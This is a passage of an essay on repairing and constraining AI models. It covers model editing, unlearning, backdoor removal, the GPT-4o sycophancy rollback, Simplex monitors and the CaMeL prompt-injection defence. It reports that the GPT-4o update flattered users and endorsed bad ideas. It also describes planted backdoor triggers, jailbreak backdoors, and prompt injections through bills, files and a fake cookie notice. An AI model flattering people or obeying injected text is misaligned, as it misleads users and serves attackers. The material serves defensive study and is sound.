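KataGo's developer explained the poor generalisation in a comment on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*. Rings of stones can differ in size, in the gaps inside them, in how solidly they connect and in the state of the stones they enclose. There are an enormous number of combinations, and they rarely occur when KataGo plays against itself, so it gets too little training on them. Any one attacker finds only one or two of the many flaws, because it stops searching once it is winning.

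The "gift" attack instead exploits superko, a rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo gives up two stones to capture one back, but superko forbids the recapture. The developer found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes, probably because the rule almost never matters in normal play. This illustrates a difference from code, because the network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids but hasn't learned to use it here.

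Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, since defending against any known attack takes little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so a more efficient way to find attacks would help most.

Later work on network design has been more encouraging. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) mixed convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the estimated chance of a successful cyclic attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they measured this on 24 existing games, which doesn't test new attacks, and the defences above also did well against old ones. KataGo has since released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that they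 analyse games significantly better at about the same speed, but it doesn't mention attacks, and better play didn't protect earlier versions.

### Editing a single fact

Adversarial training adjusts the whole network and leaves it to the algorithm to decide which weights to change. In model editing, the maintainer chooses the weights and calculates the change. The best-known method, ROME, comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats one layer's weights, W, as a lookup table. A key k, which is the pattern of activations for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, goes in, and a value Wk, which carries facts about that subject, comes out. To make the key k produce a new value v, ROME replaces W with

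W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The term v − Wk is the correction needed for this key. C is a covariance matrix that records which keys the layer usually receives, and it steers the change away from common ones. If C is the identity matrix, the new output for any input x is

W′x = Wx + (v − Wk) × (k·x)/(k·k)

so every input gets a share of the correction that depends on how much it overlaps with k.

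Suppose W is also the identity, so each key comes out unchanged, and we want to send the key (1, 0) to (0, 1). The correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The key (0, 1) has no overlap with (1, 0), so the edit doesn't affect it. But the key (0.8, 0.6) has an overlap of 0.8 and gets 80% of the correction. Its output changes from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4), which unintentionally alters another fact.

A maintainer might notice this and make a second edit to restore (0.8, 0.6). The correction is now (0.8, −0.8), and the other keys again get a share of it.

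| Key | Original output | After the first edit | After the second edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.8, 0.6) |

The second edit restores the damaged fact, but it partly undoes the first edit and disturbs the key that had been safe. Two dimensions leave little room for keys that don't overlap. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so most keys overlap much less, but it also stores far more facts.

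### What happens after many edits

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) follows the usual practice of calling an edit effective if the model gives the new answer to the edited question. This is like testing a software patch only on the input in the bug report. Tests of related questions are harder to pass. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) used ROME to edit Llama-3.1-8B's knowledge of events, one fact at a time. The model's score on questions that depend on the new fact rose from 7.08 to 17.38, which is still low, and its score on unrelated knowledge fell from 56.73 to 23.39.

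Software projects accumulate thousands of patches, and a model in long use would need many edits too. Most methods deteriorate well before that:

- *Beyond Memorization* (2025) edited medical knowledge. Training a small added set of weights, a method called LoRA, worked well for single edits, but accuracy was close to zero after 50 to 100. AlphaEdit, which tries to keep each change away from stored knowledge, still performed moderately well after 100.
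- *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a sharp drop in accuracy after only 50 edits. Two methods fell to nearly zero at 250. Two others seemed more stable, but mainly because they left unrelated answers alone, while the edits themselves increasingly failed.
- *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) made 4,000 edits in a row and found that earlier methods lost much of what they had edited, while the model's general abilities tended to decline.

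The usual tests can miss this damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tried five combinations of model and editing method with 1,000 edits each. In three of them, the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell to the level of guessing. Yet every edit counted as successful, and the standard check for unrelated answers showed no problem.

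Anand also found damage that MMLU doesn't detect. He gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passages that contradicted facts it knew and measured how strongly it preferred its own answer to the one in the passage. Before editing, this preference varied a lot between facts. After 1,000 careful LoRA edits, the model's MMLU score was unchanged, but the preference varied 36% less across unedited facts. The model had become less selective about when to trust a passage, which matters if it answers questions from documents.

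Editing is therefore more useful for an occasional urgent correction than for routine maintenance. One edit can achieve a lot, as Astra's repair of Qwen's looping showed, but the maintainer has to test much more than the edited question and repeat those tests after each new edit.

### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove a piece of knowledge or an ability, such as how to make a particular weapon. It is hard to tell whether the knowledge has gone or the model has only stopped expressing it. Deeb and Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) by fine-tuning models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on the facts left out of the fine-tuning data. If unlearning had removed those facts, the models couldn't have recovered them by training on unrelated ones.

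Zingg and colleagues still rated unlearning as not robust in 2026. Unlearning may be enough for a hosted model, whose users can't fine-tune it freely, but it gives little protection once the weights are public.

### Removing backdoors with unknown triggers

A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can train the model to ignore it, but normally only the attacker knows it. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning one backdoor can also disable others.

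In one experiment, researchers planted eight backdoors in each of four Qwen and Llama models. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Two triggers switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model for 20 steps on texts, 1% of which contained the trigger followed by the normal continuation.

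In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on clean text alone did not, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain this. The method also worked on Gaperon-8B's French and German backdoors, which were learned during pretraining. Removing one also removed the other.

The fixed sentences were the exception, as removing other backdoors barely affected them. Removing "Bob" didn't reliably disable "Alice", or vice versa. Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations in every part of the network. A removal disabled another backdoor only if it changed the network in nearly the same way as removing that backdoor directly. The other backdoor kept working up to a certain distance, then failed abruptly.

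One proposed repair is a kind of vaccination, in which developers plant harmless backdoors of their own and then remove them, hoping to disable any that an attacker has planted. The idea is clever because the defender doesn't have to find the attacker's backdoor. However, all eight triggers tested were three strange words in a row, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. An attacker could use a date or a file path instead, or design a backdoor whose removal requires very different changes to the model.

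Pruning removes or weakens the neurons that carry a backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) targeted backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They searched for any text that made the model process a harmful request like a harmless one, without trying to recover the original trigger. The results were mostly garbled strings that looked nothing like the original trigger but worked about as well.

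They then compare each neuron's average activation with and without such a string. Suppose a neuron averages 0.5 on normal requests and 2.0 when the string is present. The difference of 1.5 exceeds the limit they use for most models, so they shrink the neuron's weights to a small fraction of their original size. They do this to about 0.1% of neurons.

The table shows how often harmful requests with the original trigger succeeded, averaged over four types of attack.

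| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 81.1% | 67.9% | 65.2% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 70.7% | 55.2% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| General pruning | 20.9% | 37.0% | 32.5% | 29.9% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 54.1% | 52.7% | 1.2% | 22.6% |
| Pruning the identified neurons | 10.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The pruned models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoors in Qwen2.5 but left most of their effect in both Llama models. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell which result fine-tuning has produced.

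The 2.5% figure is probably optimistic for a real defender. Li and colleagues set the threshold in their search to 90% of the original trigger's success rate, a rate that a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure. The search also relies on knowing what the backdoor does. It wouldn't find the Lazarus backdoors, for example, if their trigger appeared in harmless requests and produced a command instead of an answer to a forbidden question.

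### Repairs with a guarantee

None of these methods guarantees that a fault is gone. Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) offers that guarantee for inputs that the maintainer specifies. Its method looks for the smallest change to one layer that makes the network's outputs correct for all of those inputs.

Repairing one layer of a ReLU network is hard because changing its weights can switch later ReLUs on or off, so the output doesn't change in proportion to the weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur run the original network alongside the repaired one and use the original to set which ReLUs are on. The output then depends linearly on the repaired layer's weights, so a linear program can find the best change or show that no change to that layer will work. The method can also cover every point in a small region. It divides the region into pieces on which the network is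 linear, and if the output is right at all the corners of a piece, it is right everywhere inside.

The guarantee covers only the inputs and answers on the list. When the expense company lowered its receipt-only limit to 400, a provable repair given all four limits would have found weights that satisfy them. With only the new limit, it could have lowered the limit for claims with both documents to 900, as the simple edit in the first section did. Later fine-tuning can also break the guarantee, so the maintainer would have to repeat the repair. The method can't help with a requirement that nobody can write as a list of right answers, such as "doesn't flatter people".

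### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

One of the best-documented failed updates made ChatGPT too flattering. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users quickly noticed that it agreed with almost anything, praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger or impulsive decisions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

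The usual tests hadn't caught the flattery. The new version did well in automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. Sculley and colleagues' principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" fits this case well, because nobody had set out to change how readily the model agreed with people.

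OpenAI first adjusted the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and this reduced the worst behaviour within hours. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

Rolling back to earlier weights is the most dependable way to repair a model. The developer already knows how the old weights behave, so they don't have to find the cause of the fault or worry about new side effects. But users lose whatever the update had improved, and rolling back only fixes faults that an update introduced. KataGo's developer couldn't have removed the cyclic weakness this way, because every strong version probably had it.

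### How a fix reaches users

With ordinary software, each user or organisation has to install the vendor's patch, and attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. In CSO's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier adds that many connected devices, such as cameras and industrial equipment, have no security team to write patches, and some can't accept them.

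A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so a fix reaches all its users at once without any action on their part, which is an advantage over most software. But a bad update also reaches everyone at once, as the GPT-4o update did. Companies that have built products on a model may find that their prompts no longer work as intended after an update, and they can't inspect the change. Some developers therefore offer dated versions that stay unchanged for a while, but customers who stay on an old version keep its faults until they switch.

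The developer of a hosted model can also add filters that block dangerous inputs or outputs while working on a better repair. Zingg and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce such filters on a downloaded model, because whoever runs it can leave them out.

Downloaded weights are the hardest case to repair, because the developer can't recall them. This permanence is also one reason open weights appeal to honest users. Zingg and colleagues note that nobody can later take the model away from these users or restrict it, so they don't depend on the developer. They can also keep a version that works for them, whereas users of a hosted model have to accept its next update.

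### Vulnerability databases

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme assigns public identification numbers to software flaws. A typical record lists a product, the affected versions and often the version that fixes the flaw.

CVE covers some faults in learned behaviour. An early example, CVE-2019-20634, concerns a Proofpoint email filter that revealed its scores in email headers, so attackers could train a copy of the model and use it to design messages that would get through. CVE-2025-32711, known as EchoLeak, concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's emails and documents. A prompt injection in an email could make the assistant leak private data. Microsoft fixed this on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

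Both records describe a fault in a particular product that lets an attacker cross a clear boundary. A weakness that lies only in a model fits the format less well. A jailbreak that works on an open-weight model may or may not work on its thousands of fine-tuned and compressed copies, and there may be no fixed version to recommend. Musser and colleagues add that some organisations retrain their models continuously, so a weakness can disappear before anyone records it, and a fix for one version may not work on another.

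It can also be unclear whether there is a vulnerability. GPT-4o's flattery made its advice significantly worse, but no attacker was involved and no security rule had been broken. The AI Incident Database would include such cases, since it collects reports of harm caused by AI systems. But it lists events, so a company can't use it to check whether its copy of a model has a known fault.

### The backlog of software flaws

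People don't always fix code promptly, even when they have a reliable way to do it. In 2026, AI tools found flaws in ordinary software much faster than maintainers could deal with them. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the number recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but that share has stayed roughly constant, so the number they exploit has grown with the total.

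Large companies can keep up to some extent. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any full year before. Many open-source projects, however, depend on a few volunteers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a confirmed fix.

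In April, Schneier doubted that AI would learn to repair flaws as easily as it finds them, because a repair requires broader testing and a better understanding of the program. If it does learn to, he thinks the advantage will shift to defenders, since attackers can no longer use a flaw in code once it is patched. That applies to each of the 4,866 flaws on Anthropic's list once someone has time to fix it. But KataGo's developer retrained the network on examples of the cyclic attack for well over a year, and it still lost to the next attacker.

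## Deciding what stays in code

For many tasks nobody can write an adequate rule, so a company cannot put everything in code, though it might prefer to because learned behaviour is hard to audit and maintain. The expense policy fits in a few lines, but a driver at a roundabout has to judge the speed of other cars, guess what a cyclist will do and notice that someone is waving them through. Programmers who try to cover such situations have to keep adding rules for special cases, and each rule can contain a bug or conflict with another.

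### Tesla's switch from driving code to a network

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), used to rely on such rules. In the release notes for version 12, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, Tesla said that a single neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced over 300,000 lines of C++ code for city driving.

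At a demonstration of version 12 of Tesla's driving software, chief executive Elon Musk said it had no explicit code for roundabouts, unlike the old version. According to InsideEVs, the car still handled a roundabout well, waiting for two approaching cars before it drove on. At a stop sign, it only slowed down and rolled over the painted line. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said only 0.5% of human drivers stop completely, which may explain the car's behaviour if the network learned from their driving. An engineer could write code that requires a speed of zero before the line, whereas the network would need more training and testing.

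It is hard to tell how much the switch improved Tesla's driving. Fortune (2025) reports crowd-sourced figures of 40 miles of city driving per critical intervention by the driver, up from 21 in earlier versions. But both figures appear to come from learned versions, because Tesla introduced the network for city driving well before it introduced it for motorways at the end of September 2024. The increase therefore suggests that the network improved, but doesn't show how it compares with the code it replaced.

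The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into crashes involving Teslas and driver assistance. One concerns a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman.

Investigators can sometimes establish who was in control during a crash. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes one such case. The public often learns less because, as Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, the federal records on such crashes are redacted. A report that the system was engaged also doesn't show that it caused the crash.

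Ordinary software can record whether FSD was on and which pedal the driver pressed, but these records don't explain why the network steered as it did. With hand-written driving code, an engineer could trace the recorded inputs to the condition that produced the decision. With a network, the engineer can replay the inputs to see whether the mistake recurs, but has to interpret a long list of activations to find out why.

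Evidence from before a crash therefore matters more, especially if the car has no driver who could take over. In September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of the process and technical data Tesla used to certify that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

### Fixed limits around a model

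A developer can train a model for the difficult part of a task and still keep some guarantees in code. The simplest way is to check the model's output before anything happens:

```
approve = model(claim) and amount < 1000
```

This system never approves a claim of 1,000 or more, whatever the weights contain. The limit holds even if the model has a backdoor or a flipped bit makes it approve everything. An auditor can confirm this by reading one line of code and checking that no other part of the system can make payments.

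The model can still make wrong decisions on claims below the 1,000 limit. Someone who knows a trigger could submit a hundred claims for 999 each and collect 99,900. The company could add a daily maximum and require at least one document, but each new rule moves more of the policy into code. If the code contains the whole policy, the company no longer needs the model.

Fixed limits are therefore most useful when the property that matters is much simpler than the task. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early is a good example, because it left the rest of the game to the network. Permissions are another, because an agent without access to a password can't leak it, however badly it behaves.

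### The Simplex architecture

Unlike a rejected expense claim, which can wait for a person to review it, a moving vehicle needs a safe alternative immediately. The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha (2001), provides one. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, a monitor checks whether the situation is still safe, and a simpler controller takes over if it isn't. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. They have since used the idea in flight control and spacecraft, and with learned controllers.

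Suppose a learned controller drives a vehicle at 20 metres per second, and the safe controller does nothing but brake, losing 5 metres per second every second. From a speed v, it needs

v² / (2 × 5)

metres to stop, or 40 metres at this speed. If the monitor checks the situation every tenth of a second, it has to allow for the worst thing the learned controller could do before the next check. Suppose that is to accelerate by 3 metres per second every second. The vehicle would then travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs another 41.2 metres to stop. So the monitor should switch to the safe controller if a stationary obstacle is less than 43.2 metres away.

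This guarantee doesn't depend on the learned controller, so nobody has to verify its weights. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The safe controller only has to keep the vehicle safe, even if it drives poorly. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds that the monitor can return control to the better-performing controller once the system is safe and stable again.

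However, the guarantee depends on the numbers in the calculation. On ice, the brakes might slow the vehicle by only 2 metres per second every second, and it would need 100 metres to stop instead of 40. The monitor also needs the obstacle's position. If this comes from a neural network that fails to detect a pedestrian, the vehicle still hits them even though the calculation is correct. Some tasks may have no simple safe action, since even stopping is dangerous in the middle of a motorway.

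A second copy of the learned controller would help very little as a fallback. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault that affects every identical copy at once, and the established defence is to use different designs. Separately trained networks also call for caution, because an adversarial input that fools one often fools others.

### CaMeL and untrusted data

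Separating capability from authority can also protect a language-model agent against prompt injection. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published CaMeL, which adds ordinary code to control what happens to the data. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls it the first defence he has seen whose designers claim strong guarantees.

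Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. CaMeL would turn the request into a program like this:

```
bill    = read_file("bill.txt")
account = ask_quarantined("Find the account", bill)
amount  = ask_quarantined("Find the amount", bill)
send_money(account, amount)
```

It works as follows:

1. A "privileged" model writes the program from the user's request alone. It never sees the bill.
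2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the bill and returns the account and the amount. It can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. Values derived from untrusted data get an untrusted label too.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks these labels and allows or refuses the call. The system can also ask the user.

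If the bill contains a hidden instruction to email the user's files to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no step that sends an email. But the hidden text could make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. Splitting the agent into two models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also needs the labels and policies.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other agents, but later tests showed a substantial loss. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools while attackers plant instructions in the data. They ran each task three times, with two different models.

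| Model | Policy checks | Ordinary tasks solved | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Planning before reading any untrusted data had already stopped nearly all the attacks. The policy checks stopped the last few, but they also blocked nearly half of the useful work. The percentages are rough because there were only 16 tasks, and some of the attack runs didn't finish. Still, *SecureClaw* (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger set. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL solved only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system solved 59.

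In two of the five successful attacks in the table, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named, which gave the attacker control again. The separation between instructions and data therefore depends on how well the model's program maintains it.

Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without policy checks on systems in which a main agent gives tasks to other agents. On industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a separate benchmark, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, though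 an attacker who adapts to the model might do better than the benchmark's fixed attacks.

The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent passed untrusted text to another, which treated it as an instruction from its user. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the system as a whole was insecure. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, which stopped every attack in the benchmark but lowered task success by about three more points on average.

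Planning in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner can't see which windows or buttons will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write many alternative branches, about 40 per plan compared with 4 in AgentDojo. This kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could no longer add steps, but they could still influence which branch the agent took. In one attack, an advertisement looked like a cookie notice, so the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website.

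The interpreter can also have bugs. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable as secret only if a secret condition actually leads the program to change it. If the program leaves the variable unchanged whenever a bank balance is high, the variable reveals something about the balance but is not labelled secret. A researcher can find and correct such an error by reading the code. Garby and colleagues also built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that rules out this kind of leak.

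### Turning a trained policy into a decision tree

Wrapping a network in code leaves the network itself unreadable. Another option is to train a network and then extract a simpler program that does the same job. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a method for this called VIPER. It turns a policy (a function that chooses an action in each situation) into a decision tree of yes-or-no questions.

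A tree trained only on the network's own games would learn little about recovering from its own mistakes. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, adds these choices to the data and trains a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

It also gives more weight to situations where a mistake would be costly:

weight = value of the best action − value of the worst action

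Suppose the ball in the video game Pong is far away, and the best and worst moves are worth 10 and 9.9 points. The weight is the difference, 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the values are 10 and 9, the weight is 1, so this situation appears ten times as often in the training data. The tree can then use its limited number of questions on situations where the choice of move makes a larger difference.

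The resulting Pong tree had 769 nodes and got a perfect score, like the original network. An older method that didn't use the weights needed 7,967 nodes. For each of five game situations, Bastani and colleagues calculated in under three seconds how much the inputs could change before the tree chose a different move. For a neural network, Reluplex, the tool from the aircraft study, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same situations and produced no result within an hour on the fifth.

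However, the tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, which other software had to extract from the screen image. A proof about the tree doesn't cover errors in that software.

A tree can achieve a perfect score and still behave differently from the network it was extracted from. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that never lost in testing. A verification tool found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree could miss the ball. The original network didn't fail there, so the extraction had introduced a new fault. But the researchers could see which decision was wrong, so they added one node to correct it and proved that the repaired tree never loses. They had no such proof for the network, which may have had other faults.

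More complicated tasks need larger trees. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes. It scored 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can trace any single decision in a tree that large but can't follow the whole tree. A verification tool may still be able to check it. An exact translation, like the Python version of Astra's Breakout network, would avoid the loss in score, but researchers have shown this only for small networks that language models wrote.

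### Moving an agent's logic into its weights

Some agent developers are trying to move behaviour from code into the model. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and enforces permissions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that changing only the harness can alter an agent's performance by up to a factor of six. It also describes attempts to train the model to behave as if it had a specialised harness, so that developers can remove the harness afterwards.

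*SkillScaffold* (2026) shows that a model can absorb at least some of this outside help. During training, the model received written strategies for problems it couldn't solve alone. Later in training, the researchers tested it without the strategies on problems where the strategies had helped early on. Its success rate had risen by 65.0 percentage points on simulated science experiments, 29.6 on household tasks and 16.6 on customer service. The 19.7-point rise on online shopping is compatible with no improvement. The problems came from the training set, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

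A model may be able to learn only part of what a harness does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model that can carry out every step of a harness may still be unable to represent the whole computation. A developer might then need a larger model to replace a fairly small piece of code.

Strategies are also safer to move from code into a model than permissions are. A harness that blocks an agent from sending files outside the company does so every time. A model trained on examples of such refusals might still send the files if a prompt differs from those its training covered. A developer who removes the harness has to keep that check somewhere else.

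Developers can also improve an agent without changing its weights. In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026), the model stays fixed while an optimiser rewrites the harness code, and performance on a separate set of tasks determines which versions are accepted. Reviewers can compare each new version with the old one line by line, but the model the code calls is as hard to inspect as before.

### Why code can't decide whether to pay a bill

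Code can restrict an agent's payments to approved accounts and to amounts below a limit. But if an approved supplier sends a bill below the limit for work it never did, the payment still goes through. To refuse it, someone has to know what the company ordered, whether the work was finished and whether the price was reasonable.

Garby and colleagues' own agent had a version of this problem. Two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent did what the user asked, and the labels could not show that the new request was malicious.

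A stricter rule would have stopped this attack. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one that forbids payments if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data, and its system can check that a program follows the rule before running it. But a legitimate bill is also untrusted data, so the agent couldn't pay it either. When Garby and colleagues stopped their agent from treating any such data as trusted, the share of ordinary tasks it solved with one model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75% to 62.5%.

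The other designs have the same limitation. A Simplex monitor could switch to "don't pay", but it would need a rule for when to do so, and an unpaid bill can also cause harm. A decision tree would show exactly why the agent paid, but it can only test the information it receives.

The system could ask a person to approve each payment, but Willison warns that people who get too many of these requests may start saying yes to everything.
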